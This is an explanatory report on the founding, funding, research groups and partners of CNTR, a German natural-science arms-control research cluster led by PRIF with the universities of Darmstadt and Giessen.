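# The Cluster for Natural and Technical Science Arms Control Research (CNTR): founding, funding and partners

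## How CNTR came about, from the 2019 recommendations to the start in 2023

The Cluster for Natural and Technical Science Arms Control Research (CNTR) is a German research alliance in which natural scientists, engineers and political scientists study weapons technology and its control. The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) leads it, with the Technical University of Darmstadt and Justus Liebig University Giessen as partners, and Germany's Federal Foreign Office funds it. CNTR began work in January 2023. As of April 2026, it planned to present the new issue of its yearly report, the CNTR Monitor, online on 5 November 2026 (*Virtual Book Launch*, 2026).

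PRIF is a research institute that studies the causes of violent conflict and the conditions of peace. According to PRIF (2025), it was founded in 1970. The federal government and the state of Hesse fund it, and since 2009 it has belonged to the Leibniz Association, an umbrella body of non-university research institutes. Until 2023 it used the German name Hessische Stiftung Friedens- und Konfliktforschung, so older documents call it HSFK.

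Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use, together with the measures that make the limits work. Besides disarmament, PRIF's *Engage in Dialogue* (2024) includes confidence building, the containment of new weapons technologies and efforts to keep opponents talking. Verification is the part of arms control that checks, by inspection, measurement or data analysis, whether a state keeps its commitments, and much of it is natural science. For example, plants that reprocess nuclear fuel release the noble gas krypton-85, so air samples can reveal an undeclared plant (Reuter, Altmann and colleagues, 2020, *Zur naturwissenschaftlich-technischen Friedens- und Konfliktforschung*). Inspectors who watch a state dismantle a nuclear warhead need an instrument to confirm that the warhead is real. Biological weapons are banned, but there is no agreed mechanism for verifying the ban. Political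 scientists can study why states accept or refuse such checks, but designing them takes physicists, chemists, biologists and computer scientists, and by the late 2010s Germany had few of these left in peace research.

### What the Council of Science and Humanities found in 2019

The Council of Science and Humanities (Wissenschaftsrat) advises Germany's federal and state governments on research and universities. Its advice had shaped peace research before. Hesse founded PRIF in 1970 and Hamburg founded the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH) in 1971, and both state governments expressly cited recommendations that the Council had issued in May 1970. In December 2016 the federal research ministry, prompted by the Bundestag, asked the Council to evaluate the whole field. A working group collected data from 18 university and 17 non-university institutions, and the Council adopted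 the resulting report, *Empfehlungen zur Weiterentwicklung der Friedens- und Konfliktforschung*, at a meeting in Giessen in July 2019.

The Council's overall verdict was favourable. It found 32 professorships for peace or conflict research at 21 universities, about half of them in political science, and well over 250 active researchers. PRIF was the largest of the three publicly funded institutes that concentrate on the field. It had a core budget of 4.04 million euros in 2017 and just under half of the three institutes' 95 researchers.

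The Council's one exception to its praise was natural-science and technical peace research, where it saw a glaring loss of expertise. Germany had long been an international leader in this field. Experienced researchers had retired, and their institutions had mostly cut their posts or given them to other subjects. Hardly any younger researchers were ready to succeed them. There were only two professorships, one at the University of Hamburg and a fairly new one at the Technical University of Darmstadt. RWTH Aachen had a fixed-term junior professorship that covered relevant topics but did not have the field in its title. PRIF and IFSH each had a thinly staffed research group in this area.

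Meanwhile, the Foreign Office had told the Wissenschaftsrat in a letter that it needed more advice on conventional and nuclear arms control, on verification, on identifying biological and chemical agents and preventing their spread, and on cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. The Wissenschaftsrat concluded that German institutes could no longer meet this need. New cybersecurity centres in Saarbrücken, Bochum and elsewhere worked mostly from an information-technology angle and made no systematic use of the social sciences. The Foreign Office could at least turn to laboratories under other ministries, including the Robert Koch Institute, for advice on biological weapons.

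The remedy that the Council proposed to the federal and state governments was quite specific:

- They should expand the field at two or more sites where it already had an institutional base, usually with two permanent leadership posts at each, plus fixed-term posts for researchers still qualifying.
- Physicists and computer scientists should fill most of the posts. Biologists and chemists should get posts too if existing institutions, such as the ministries' own laboratories, could not meet the need in their subjects.
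- A site outside the universities should tie itself closely to one, above all by appointing its research leaders jointly with a university. This would keep them in touch with their home disciplines and make it easier to recruit students.
- Natural scientists should work closely with social scientists, preferably inside the same institution.

CNTR follows much of this design. PRIF is a social-science institute outside the universities, it already had a small group in the field, and it now shares a new professorship with Darmstadt. However, CNTR set up a group on biological and chemical weapons at the outset, although the Council had made posts in those subjects conditional. More seriously, the Council wanted permanent posts, but CNTR started on a four-year grant. The Council had already welcomed two fixed-term measures that the Foreign Office had recently begun to fund, one at IFSH and one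 at PRIF, as well as a new funding line of the German Foundation for Peace Research, but judged that such measures could not secure the expertise permanently.

### The response from the field in 2020

In May 2020, four scientists whose own field stood to gain from this part of the recommendations published the longest response to it. Christian Reuter taught computer science at Darmstadt, Jürgen Altmann worked on physics and disarmament at the Technical University of Dortmund, Malte Göttsche worked on nuclear verification at RWTH Aachen, and Mirko Himmel worked at Hamburg's centre for science and peace research. They agreed emphatically with the Council and explained why the field could not recover without outside help.

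Reuter and colleagues argued that the field is too small for universities to build it up on their own initiative. It also falls between faculties. A professor who combines physics with international politics belongs fully to neither department, and the institutes outside the universities lean towards either the natural or the social sciences. A faculty is therefore very unlikely to reassign a vacant chair to peace research.

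The four also distinguished research that begins with a political problem but then spends years on questions of physics or chemistry from research that has to give politicians usable answers quickly and depends on social scientists from the beginning. Both need knowledge and methods that outlast a single project. Reuter and colleagues concluded that Germany needed several strong sites, each with several leadership positions, and that funding should aim to make the sites permanent. They noted that the Foreign Office wanted to take part in the funding "at least temporarily".

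Two of the four, Reuter and Göttsche, later led research groups in CNTR. Reuter has co-headed its group on emerging disruptive technologies. Göttsche moved to Darmstadt in June 2024 to take up a professorship that, according to TU Darmstadt's *Research for nuclear arms control*, was set up jointly with PRIF as part of the cluster.

### What the Foreign Office already funded

The Foreign Office began spending money on the problem before the Council's report came out. In 2019 it started a doctoral programme with PRIF called "Perspectives of Arms Control". PRIF and the ministry jointly selected four doctoral researchers, who each did at least one three-month placement in the ministry. Jana Baldus, who was writing about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, spent a month in New York as a member of the German delegation to the treaty's review conference. She had read treaty documents back to 1995,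 so she could tell the diplomats which topics earlier conferences had already covered. Anna-Katharina Ferl helped prepare German positions for talks on autonomous weapons, Matthias Schwarz followed how the ministry plans and pays for small-arms projects in Kenya and Nigeria, and Sascha Hach worked on Germany's votes in the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly.

The programme ended for this first group in 2024, and two new doctoral students began in 2025. It seems to have worked as a way of training specialists. PRIF reports that Baldus went on to advise on nuclear arms control at a London think tank and that Ferl took a postdoctoral post at Stanford. However, only Hach stayed at PRIF. The work PRIF describes was largely political science, so four doctoral posts of this kind could do little about the shortage of physicists and chemists.

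Much more money went to Hamburg. In January 2019, half a year before the Council adopted its recommendations, IFSH began a project on arms control and emerging technologies with a grant from the Foreign Office. IFSH's *Review-Bericht Forschungs- und Transferprojekt Rüstungskontrolle und Neue Technologien* (2021), which the project's own staff wrote for a review initiated by the ministry, describes the background. Governments needed more expertise because arms control treaties were breaking down, but the German research community in the field had been shrinking for years. The report attributes this decline to retirements, little or no funding and poorer career prospects, much as the Council did. The ministry's planning staff decided to fund a large project, and IFSH got it because of the arms control expertise it had built up over decades, including in the natural sciences.

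The grant came to 3,976,138 euros for 2019 to 2022, in line with the sum of up to one million euros a year that Maas announced at Hamburg's city hall in May 2019 (Maas 2019, *Speech by Foreign Minister Heiko Maas*). He presented the project as a result of the 2018 coalition agreement, in which the governing parties had promised to strengthen academic expertise in peace and conflict research. The city of Hamburg added 450,000 euros. More than 150 people applied for the first eight research posts, and by the end of 2019 the team had ten researchers, four of them natural scientists. A group around the physicist Moritz Kütt worked on a way to monitor Russian intermediate-range missiles by satellite after the treaty banning them had collapsed. IFSH called the project the largest ever funded in German arms control research.

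According to IFSH's *Research and Transfer Project Arms Control and Emerging Technologies*, a high-ranking panel evaluated the Hamburg project favourably, and the Foreign Office renewed its grant for four more years, until 2026. The second phase began in January 2023, at the same time as CNTR. The Foreign Office was then funding this kind of research at two sites, the minimum the Council had asked for, though only for a limited period at each. The matching dates may be due as much to budget cycles as to any plan.

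### From groundwork to public launch

CNTR first appears in the record for 2022. *Prüfung der Jahresrechnung 2022*, the auditors' report on PRIF's accounts, includes a review of the year by the institute's management. The auditors did not check this review for accuracy, so it is PRIF's own account. Management wrote that CNTR had laid the foundation for bringing natural-science and technical expertise into peace research systematically, and that start-up funding from the Foreign Office would allow PRIF and its two partner universities to recruit natural scientists together. The hiring evidently still lay ahead, because PRIF's scientific advisory board named integrating these new colleagues as the biggest challenge of the coming months. The review gives no day or month for the Foreign Office's approval of the grant.

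The funding period began in January 2023, according to PRIF's *Cluster for Natural and Technical Science Arms Control Research (CNTR)*, and the group on emerging disruptive technologies formed the same year. PRIF presented the alliance to the press on 26 September 2023. By then CNTR had its own website in German and English, whose launch PRIF had announced in *Research Alliance CNTR Goes Online*. In the September press release (PRIF, 2023), Christopher Daase, the project's leader and the institute's deputy director, said that by founding the cluster and setting up the new professorship in Darmstadt, PRIF was doing its part to put the Council's recommendations into practice.

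This link probably explains why 2019 can look like CNTR's founding year. PRIF says that the cluster's researchers cooperate in line with recommendations "formulated in 2019", and a hurried reader may apply that date to the cluster itself. The Council's recommendations for the natural sciences do not name any institute, or any alliance of three institutes, as a future site. The doctoral programme adds to the confusion because it also started in 2019, at the same institute and with money from the same ministry. It was a separate project, however, and continued under its own name after CNTR had begun.

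A founding date of 2020 is also implausible. In May of that year, Reuter and colleagues described the field as badly under-represented and called for new structures. Reuter worked at Darmstadt and later became head of a CNTR group, so he would hardly have left out an alliance his own university had already joined.

CNTR's founding is best dated to 2023, or to January 2023 if a month is needed. The grant period began that month, and in September PRIF called the cluster "newly founded in 2023". PRIF's statements give different end years for the grant but the same start year. There is some case for 2022, because PRIF listed the cluster among that year's achievements and already had the ministry's support. However, the management described this as a foundation on which work could start, and the scientists had yet to arrive. September 2023 is too late, since the press release introduced a cluster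 that already existed and a website that was already online.

### The war in Ukraine and the question of who proposed the cluster

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022, the same year as the groundwork for CNTR. PRIF opens its description of the project with the war, which it argues has dramatically raised awareness of the dangers of new military technology, nuclear weapons, chemical and biological agents and digital warfare. Drones, precise air defence and cyber operations showed how far technology can shift the balance on a battlefield. PRIF also points to Russian disinformation about alleged chemical and biological weapons activities in Ukraine, and holds that such weapons create uncertainty even when a state uses them only for propaganda. It further cites the use of chemical weapons in Syria, nerve agent attacks and the pandemic.

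PRIF's argument concerns awareness, and PRIF does not claim in it that the war led to the cluster. The 2019 recommendations were two and a half years old when the invasion began, and the Foreign Office had already been funding arms control research in Hamburg and Frankfurt for three years. The war may well have made it easier to find money for a further project. It also changed the daily work at PRIF. HSFK reported that the war and its consequences took up a considerable part of the international security department's research and advice in 2022. The participants' publications do not show whether the ministry would have funded CNTR without the war.

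No public record shows who first proposed the cluster. IFSH says the ministry's planning staff made the decision on the Hamburg project, but PRIF has published nothing comparable on CNTR, so the idea may have come from the institute, the ministry or one of the universities. The only hint is Daase's remark in the September 2023 press release that PRIF was very glad to have found Reuter and the Giessen chemist Peter R. Schreiner as partners. That sounds as if PRIF had the project first and then looked for scientists to join it, though a courteous remark in a press release is weak evidence.

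## The Foreign Office grant and the plan for permanent funding

A German research institute such as PRIF has two kinds of funding. Core funding is the annual budget that the federal and state governments give it for its permanent tasks. Third-party funding is money that it wins for a particular project and a fixed period, for instance from a ministry, a foundation or the European Union. When a project ends, the researchers hired for it usually have to leave unless the institute finds another way to pay them.

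CNTR started on third-party funding. PRIF's *Verwendungsnachweis 2023* (2024), a yearly statement to funders on how the institute used their money, reports that the Foreign Office is funding CNTR for four years. Counted from January 2023, the grant ends in December 2026. PRIF's *Facts and Figures* for 2025 lists the ministry as the sponsor of CNTR, the doctoral programme in arms control, and an assessment of what feminist foreign policy has achieved in that field.

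The grant was start-up funding (*Anschubfinanzierung* in PRIF's accounts for 2022), so PRIF needed another funder to support the cluster in the long run. By the end of September 2023, days after presenting CNTR to the press, the institute already had a recommendation for permanent funding from 2025.

### How large the grant is

PRIF records its third-party income by department, not by project, so its accounts do not show the total for CNTR. The figures for the international security department, which includes CNTR, give a sense of scale: its third-party income rose from 691,409 euros in 2022 to 1,683,686 euros in 2023, the cluster's first year.

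The increase of 992,277 euros can't be assumed to be the first instalment of the grant, because the department has many other funders. According to HSFK, in 2022 they included the German Research Foundation, the German Foundation for Peace Research, the federal research ministry, the state of Hesse and the EU. The department's third-party income had already grown by about two thirds between 2021 and 2022, before the CNTR grant began. Any project that started or ended in 2023 would also have changed the total.

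The two partner universities make the grant harder to trace in PRIF's accounts. If the Foreign Office pays them directly, their share does not appear there. If PRIF receives the whole grant and passes part of it on, its income includes money it did not spend itself. Payments also arrive at different times from the work they fund. At the end of 2023, PRIF put 2.25 million euros of unspent project money from all its departments into reserve.

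The department's third-party income then fell to 1,289,155 euros in 2024 and 1,089,728 euros in 2025, although CNTR gained a third research group in that time. Over the three years, it came to about 4.06 million euros from all funders. That total includes money for other projects, so the department must have received less than that for CNTR. PRIF's share of the grant is therefore unlikely to be much larger than the almost 4 million euros the ministry gave the Hamburg project for its first four years, and it may well be smaller.

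This is still a lot of money for an institute of PRIF's size. Its total income in 2023 was 12.99 million euros, including 1.74 million of project money carried over from earlier years. New third-party income made up 5.72 million of the total, up from 3.19 million in 2022, and the security department brought in 29 per cent of it.

### How a small strategic special item works

PRIF's plan for the time after the grant was a small strategic special item (*Kleiner strategischer Sondertatbestand*). This is an addition to a Leibniz institute's core budget that allows it to take on a new task for good. An institute cannot simply ask its own state government for one, because the federal government and all the German states share the cost. The process has several steps:

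1. The institute works out what the new task would cost and applies within the Leibniz Association. The application form includes a budget plan.
2. The association ranks the applications from its institutes. According to Leibniz-Gemeinschaft (2024), it does so partly by their strategic benefit to the association as a whole.
3. The Joint Science Conference (GWK), in which the federal and state governments agree on the research they fund together, recommends which projects should go into the Leibniz budget for a later year. It recommended PRIF's at the end of September 2023, for 2025.
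4. The GWK adopts the budget for that year. It did so for 2025 on 22 November 2024, when it granted the Leibniz institutes almost 1.45 billion euros in total, as GWK (2024) announced.
5. The money reaches the institute through the science ministry of its home state, together with the rest of its core funding.

The finance ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia sets out the fixed cost-sharing formula in its budget notes. The federal government pays half, the home state normally pays three quarters of the other half, and all the states together pay the rest. PRIF received 992,000 euros for its special item in 2025. By this formula, about 496,000 euros came from the federal government, 372,000 from Hesse and 124,000 from the states jointly.

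The process is slow. Fifteen months passed between the recommendation and the first year of funding, and PRIF must have prepared its application before that, when CNTR had barely begun work. PRIF is already planning its next special item, for a centre to study political polarisation around the world. Its scientific advisory board endorsed the idea in April 2026, but the institute does not intend to apply until 2029. A four-year grant leaves little time for this process, so PRIF could hardly have waited to see the cluster's results before applying.

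### What the permanent money pays for

In PRIF's *Verwendungsnachweis 2025* (2026), which the institute's director signed in June 2026, management reports that PRIF obtained the special item it had applied for in 2025 and can now make CNTR permanent. The 992,000 euros made up about a sixth of the 6.02 million that PRIF received that year under the federal and state agreement on Leibniz institutes. The sum is almost the same as the rise in the security department's third-party income in 2023, but this is probably a coincidence. PRIF calculated the special item post by post, while the earlier figure is the difference between two years' income from many funders.

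PRIF planned to use the money as follows, and spent considerably less of it in the first year:

| Use of the special item in 2025 | Planned (euros) | Spent (euros) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Joint professorship with TU Darmstadt, with student assistant | 157,000 | 139,249 |
| Staff for emerging disruptive technologies | 160,000 | 153,286 |
| Staff for chemical and biological weapons control | 160,000 | 90,250 |
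| Staff for ecology, climate and conflict | 160,000 | 74,021 |
| Knowledge transfer and public relations | 111,000 | 80,034 |
| Project management, financial control, IT and data | 143,000 | 130,392 |
| Research materials, events, publications and other non-staff costs | 101,000 | 53,547 |
| Total | 992,000 | 720,779 |

Each of the three research groups in the table gets one full-time researcher, one at 65 per cent and a student assistant. PRIF also uses its existing budget to pay the head of the ecology group and half the salary of the head of the chemical and biological weapons group, which came to 141,808 euros in 2025.

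PRIF carried the unspent 271,221 euros, more than a quarter of the year's money, over to 2026. The largest underspending was on the posts for ecology and for chemical and biological weapons. The ecology group was new in 2025, so PRIF probably filled some of these posts partway through the year. PRIF also spent only 6,804 of the 23,000 euros budgeted for a conference, and none of the 3,000 euros budgeted for consultations with the Foreign Office. The consultation budget suggests that PRIF expects to keep advising the ministry after the ministry stops funding the cluster.

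The special item does more than continue the Foreign Office's project under another funder. Its official title refers to natural-science and technical peace and conflict research, which is broader than the arms control research in CNTR's name. This is why it can pay for a group on ecology, climate and conflict, which studies, among other things, how environmental change affects conflicts and how wars affect the environment. Since the end of 2025, this group has belonged to PRIF's department for transnational politics, while CNTR's other groups belong to another department.

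Conversely, the permanent budget provides little or no money for some of CNTR's work. PRIF's third arms control group, Science for Nuclear Diplomacy, works on verifying nuclear arms control. The special item pays for the professor who leads the group and set aside 4,000 euros for a student assistant, but it has no line for the group's other researchers. It also has no line for payments to Giessen, or to Darmstadt apart from the professorship. PRIF writes that the item can finance the CNTR project's staff "anteilig" (in part).

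This is nevertheless progress towards the permanent posts that the Council of Science and Humanities called for in 2019, because PRIF's core budget now includes a yearly sum for natural-science and technical peace research. However, permanent funding does not by itself create permanent jobs. At the end of 2025, 52 of PRIF's 68 researchers were on fixed-term contracts, including 18 doctoral researchers. Two years earlier, 55 of 69 were on such contracts.

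### Growing third-party income and the expected deficit

The special item came when PRIF was short of core funding and had more project money than it wanted. In 2023 third-party funding made up 41 per cent of its budget, against a target of 20 per cent. Management wrote that the permanent budget should pay for the core of the research, and that so many projects were hard to administer.

In April 2024 the advisory board, a group of outside scholars, regarded the growth in third-party funding as a sign of success but also as a risk. It advised PRIF to be more selective and to decide which kinds of project it wanted most. The board was more alarmed about the core budget, which PRIF expected to grow by only 1.5 per cent while wages and energy costs were rising much faster. PRIF had also promised permanent contracts to some of its staff and agreed to costly terms to keep its director, Nicole Deitelhoff,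 who had an offer from Berlin. Management therefore expected the institute to run a structural deficit, in which regular costs exceed regular income.

PRIF's executive board planned to cut running costs and leave vacant posts unfilled. The advisory board was seriously worried that this would weaken peace research while several wars were under way, and appealed to the governments to raise PRIF's budget.

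The special item relieved this pressure only a little, because PRIF has to spend it on the new task. The main part of the core grant, which excludes this item, fell slightly from 4.83 million euros in 2023 to 4.76 million in 2025. PRIF concedes that it will still need third-party income to cover some of the costs that core funding is supposed to pay for. Losing a large grant could therefore hurt the rest of the institute as well as the project it funds.

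By 2025 PRIF's target for the third-party share had risen to 30 per cent, and the actual share was 39 per cent. In April 2026 the advisory board told the institute to find a plausible way to lower the share or to explain openly why it needs so much project money. This seems fair, since the board had given similar advice two years earlier and the gap between the target and the actual share had narrowed mostly because the target rose.

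### The 2026 evaluation and the end of the grant

When the board gave this advice, it had in mind PRIF's evaluation, which was due in December 2026. Every Leibniz institute has to undergo regular evaluation. Under the Leibniz-Gemeinschaft's *Geschäftsordnung des Senatsausschusses Evaluierung* (2013), an independent committee assesses the institute and drafts a statement for the association's senate. The federal and state governments then use this statement to decide whether the institute still deserves their funding. The special item is part of that funding, so even CNTR's permanent money depends in the long run on PRIF's evaluation.

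PRIF began preparing for the evaluation in 2024 and revised its research programme for it. The evaluators rate each department separately, so the security department, whose most distinctive project is CNTR, will receive its own rating. In its latest assessment, the advisory board called CNTR's contribution extremely innovative and unique, with a reach far beyond that of any competitor in the world that it knew of, but asked the department to explain better how its projects fit together. The board wrote this while helping PRIF prepare for the evaluation, so its praise is weaker evidence than the evaluators' judgement will be. PRIF will probably not have the senate's statement before the Foreign Office grant runs out at the end of the month.

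As of June 2026, PRIF had not reported any renewal or extension of that grant. In the editorial of its review of 2025, PRIF announced that the federal research ministry had extended all four peace research networks in which the institute takes part. It also praised CNTR's success but mentioned no new money from the Foreign Office. PRIF feared that restructuring inside the Foreign Office would sacrifice successful models of German foreign policy to a purely military idea of security, but it did not connect this concern with CNTR.

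A second grant would have a precedent, because the Foreign Office renewed its funding for the Hamburg project after the first four years. But it gave CNTR the first grant as start-up funding, and it can now point out that the federal and state governments have taken over part of the cost.

If the grant ends without a successor, the special item can still fund the professorship, the ecology group, the core of two arms control groups, and some of the staff who bring the research to politicians and the public. Any remaining money carried over from 2025 could help for a few months. PRIF or the universities would have to find other project money for the nuclear group's researchers and any university staff paid from the ministry's grant, or pay them from their own budgets, and PRIF has little to spare in its budget.

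## Partners, leadership and staff

CNTR's website shows the logos of PRIF and the universities of Darmstadt and Giessen under "Project partners". PRIF also describes the cluster as an alliance between these three in its press release of 3 November 2026, *Technologien, die Erkenntnisse für die Sicherheitspolitik liefern*. In practice, being a university partner means supplying a professor to lead or co-lead a research group. PRIF lists the Foreign Office separately, as the donor.

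Working with CNTR's researchers does not make an institution a partner. PRIF's specialists on biological and chemical weapons also belong to CBWNet, a network funded by the federal research ministry. IFSH and the University of Hamburg are members of CBWNet but not of CNTR. Jürgen Altmann, one of the four scientists who responded to the Council in 2020, reviewed drafts of the first CNTR Monitor, according to CNTR's *Editorial* (2024), but his university is not a partner either.

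### The three research groups

All three groups belong to PRIF's international security department. Two of them each have two heads, a professor from a partner university and a researcher from PRIF. PRIF's review of 2025 names only the PRIF researcher as head of each of these two groups. The review covers the institute's own organisation, while the professors co-head the groups within the CNTR project.

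PRIF set up the **Emerging Disruptive Technologies** group in 2023 with Darmstadt's computer science department. It studies technologies that could overturn the military balance, such as autonomous weapons and cyber operations. Its heads are Christian Reuter, a professor of computer science who runs the research group PEASEC at Darmstadt, and Niklas Schörnig, a political scientist and economist at PRIF. Schörnig headed the group at PRIF in 2024 and 2025, and PEASEC's *CNTR Monitor 2025* lists Reuter as co-head.

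In April 2024 PRIF listed two other members, the computer scientist Thomas Reinhold and Liska Suckau. According to PRIF's *Liska Suckau*, she took a degree in mechanical engineering in Dresden, then studied political science in Amsterdam and security in Leiden, and joined CNTR in 2023. Jana Baldus and Anna-Katharina Ferl, from the Foreign Office's doctoral programme, were then associated with the group. Reinhold and Suckau were still writing for the CNTR Monitor in November 2025.

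**Biological and chemical weapons control.** This group also began in 2023. Its partner is Giessen's Department of Biology and Chemistry. Peter R. Schreiner, professor of organic chemistry there, heads the group with Una Jakob of PRIF, who has written about the diplomacy of the Biological Weapons Convention. CNTR calls the group Chemical and Biological Weapons Control, while PRIF calls it Biological and Chemical Disarmament and Security in its reviews of 2024 and 2025.

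The only other member on PRIF's April 2024 list was Kadri Reis, who later co-edited the CNTR Monitor 2025. Jakob was still head at PRIF in 2025. Schreiner's current role is less well documented. PRIF named him as co-head in April 2024, and its undated *Research Group Biological and Chemical Weapons Control* also gives him that title. He did not co-author the 2025 Monitor, although Reuter did, so he may contribute more through advice and access to chemists than through writing.

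**Science for Nuclear Diplomacy.** The newest of CNTR's groups started in June 2024 under the physicist Malte Göttsche. It works at both PRIF and Darmstadt's physics department, and its members appear on several lists:

- In June 2026 TU Darmstadt listed Göttsche, the junior group leader Yan Jie Schnellbach and the team assistant Birgit Reß.
- Undated, TU Darmstadt's *Research Methods* adds Sarah Friedrich, Robin Tobias Mentel and Adhitya Sekhar. With Schnellbach they form the team of nuSENTRY, a project that aims to monitor reactors by detecting the antineutrinos they emit.
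- In October 2026 VeSPoTec, a separate consortium on nuclear verification, listed Robin E. Möser and Laura Mertes as members of the group, with posts at PRIF and Darmstadt.

According to HKHLR's *Physics Meets Peace Research*, Fabian Unruh managed the group's project on a Darmstadt supercomputer in 2024 and 2025. Unruh also wrote for the 2025 Monitor. Most of the researchers on these lists appear under a project other than CNTR. PRIF's permanent budget has no line for them, but that will matter less if those projects pay them.

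PRIF publishes staff numbers only for the whole institute, which employed 112 people in 2025. The author list that PRIF published with the CNTR Monitor in November 2025 gives a rough idea of the size of the cluster's research team. It has sixteen names, including every group head except Schreiner. Some of the authors may not have been on CNTR's payroll, and the list leaves out support staff. Elisabeth Waczek, PRIF's officer for knowledge transfer, edited and typeset the Monitor and was still the press contact in November 2026. An undated author's note in *Learning Units*, an online course on arms control, lists Frank Kuhn, a doctoral researcher at PRIF, as CNTR's project coordinator.

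### Arms control law

PRIF's April 2024 project page also mentions a research area called "Arms Control Law", which complements the scientific work. This is probably not a fourth group with its own staff, because the page describes it in one sentence and doesn't name a head, and the research menu on CNTR's website listed only the three groups in 2026.

Two lawyers at PRIF would be obvious people to cover the cluster's legal research, but neither's biography lists a role in running it. Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan, who had led an international panel on the regulation of autonomous weapons, joined the institute in 2023 and works in its group on biological and chemical weapons, according to PRIF's *Dr Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan*. Thilo Marauhn is a law professor at Giessen. According to the Asser Institute's *Prof. Dr Thilo Marauhn*, he also holds an endowed chair in arms control law and has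 headed PRIF's research group on international law since 2016. That group belongs to a different department from CNTR's.

### The joint professorship

For CNTR, TU Darmstadt and PRIF created a joint Professorship for Peace Research in Natural Sciences in the university's physics department. A university and an outside institute set up and fill a joint professorship together. The professor belongs to a university faculty, with access to its students and laboratories, and also leads research at the institute. TU Darmstadt's president, Tanja Brühl, presented the chair as a response to the Council's 2019 recommendations. The Foreign Office paid for it at first, and PRIF's permanent budget has included money for it since 2025.

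PRIF announced the chair in September 2023 in *Neue Technologien verstehen und Rüstungskontrolle stärken*, the press release that introduced the cluster, but Göttsche did not take it up until 1 June 2024, seventeen months after the grant began. Until then, the group he was to lead could hardly start. In April 2024 PRIF was still promising only two new groups on its project page, and in its accounts for 2023 it described the nuclear group as being built up while the other two were already in place. The delay probably came from the appointment procedure, since German universities often need a year or more to appoint a professor and here two institutions had to agree.

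PRIF first said the Foreign Office's funding would end in December 2026, but gave 2027 in its press releases of November 2025 and November 2026. Neither release explains the change, but the ministry may have given CNTR more time to spend money left unused because of the late start.

Göttsche came from RWTH Aachen University, where he was assistant professor of nuclear verification and disarmament until the end of May 2024. Before that he did research at Princeton. He is known for work on nuclear archaeology, which uses measurements and computer models to reconstruct how much weapons-grade material a country has produced. Inspectors could then check whether the country has declared all of it. The Council had found that Germany lacked this kind of expertise. But Göttsche was already working in the field in Germany when CNTR hired him, so his move from a fixed-term post in Aachen to a professorship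 in Hesse adds to the number of specialists in the country only if RWTH fills his old post with someone in the same field.

The chair also contributes teaching to a master's programme in peace and conflict studies that Darmstadt runs with Goethe University Frankfurt. This may help ease the shortage of specialists as much as the research does, because students can learn about the subject before they choose a career.

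### The two speakers

Christopher Daase and Göttsche are both speakers of CNTR, which means they head the cluster and represent it publicly. Daase, a political scientist, was the first to hold the role. PRIF called him the project's leader in September 2023, and TU Darmstadt called him its speaker in May 2024. In June 2024, the VeSPoTec consortium reported that Göttsche was becoming speaker, in a news item now found in its *Call for Papers*. As of June 2025, CNTR's *Terms*, the legal notice of the Monitor's website, listed both men as speakers.

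Their other posts suggest how they divide the work. Daase is PRIF's deputy director and heads the department that contains all three groups, so he can represent the cluster on the institute's executive board and influence its staffing. Göttsche leads one of the groups and connects PRIF with the physicists at Darmstadt. He has also become the more visible of the two. PRIF quoted Daase when it launched the cluster in 2023, but Göttsche when it presented the Monitor in November 2025 and November 2026. Both have edited the Monitor since its first issue.

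Outside the cluster, Göttsche chairs the board of the German Foundation for Peace Research, which gives grants in this field. The board elected him in May 2026. He had been a member since 2024 and is the first natural scientist to lead the board, according to the foundation's *Leadership Change at the DSF*. The foundation also funds work at PRIF, Göttsche's own institute, including part of its yearly Peace Report.

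### Forschungszentrum Jülich and VeSPoTec

Forschungszentrum Jülich, a large national research centre in North Rhine-Westphalia, is not a partner in CNTR. It belongs to VeSPoTec, whose full name is "Verification in a complex and unpredictable world: social, political and technical processes". The two consortia compare as follows:

| | CNTR | VeSPoTec |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Federal Foreign Office | Federal research ministry |
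| Members | PRIF, TU Darmstadt, Giessen | RWTH Aachen, Forschungszentrum Jülich, PRIF, University of Duisburg-Essen |
| Funding period | From January 2023 | A four-year first phase, then a second from 2026 to 2028 |
| Subject | New military technologies, biological and chemical weapons, nuclear arms control | Nuclear verification |

CNTR and VeSPoTec are easy to confuse because some of the same people have worked on both. Göttsche's group at RWTH coordinated VeSPoTec's first phase, which the research ministry funded with 3.2 million euros, according to India Education Diary's *RWTH*. When Göttsche moved to Hesse in 2024, he took his part of the work with him, and he now directs PRIF's contribution to the second phase. Möser and Mertes work in his group and for VeSPoTec. Lukas Rademacher, listed at RWTH in VeSPoTec's *Former Team Members*, later wrote for the CNTR Monitor 2025.

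It is harder to date when PRIF itself joined VeSPoTec. In May 2024, TU Darmstadt expected work on the project to continue in both Darmstadt and Frankfurt, and its page about the group's research lists TU Darmstadt, not PRIF, as a member. VeSPoTec's December 2025 announcement of the second phase names PRIF but not Darmstadt. Yet PRIF's *Editorial* for 2025 already lists VeSPoTec among the research networks in which the institute takes part. The most likely explanation is that PRIF took part informally through Göttsche from 2024 and became a full member with the second phase.

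Jülich has also worked directly with CNTR's funder. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Focus on nuclear disarmament* (2022) describes an exercise that the centre organised in April 2022 with the University of Hamburg, the German Foreign Office and the French foreign and defence ministries. Twenty-four experts played inspectors, officials of a state giving up nuclear weapons, and evaluators. The organisers wanted to show that states without nuclear weapons can help verify disarmament without learning how to build a bomb. The subject is close to that of Göttsche's group, but the exercise predates CNTR and was separate from it.

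There is no sign that Jülich has a formal role in the cluster. PRIF named only the two universities as its partners in September 2023, April 2024, November 2025 and November 2026. TU Darmstadt describes CNTR and VeSPoTec on the same page and mentions Jülich only under VeSPoTec. None of the three Jülich researchers on VeSPoTec's October 2026 team list (Neslihan Yanikömer, Irmgard Niemeyer and Kim Westerich-Fellner) co-wrote the CNTR Monitor 2025. Jülich's scientists very likely exchange ideas with Göttsche's group, but as members of VeSPoTec, the project they share.

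### Natural scientists in a social-science institute

In its comments on 2022, PRIF's scientific advisory board named the integration of natural scientists as the main challenge. A year later, it praised their hiring as a great success but regarded their integration as extremely important. It urged PRIF to deal actively with the difficulties, such as the different publication requirements that researchers in the sciences and engineering may have to meet.

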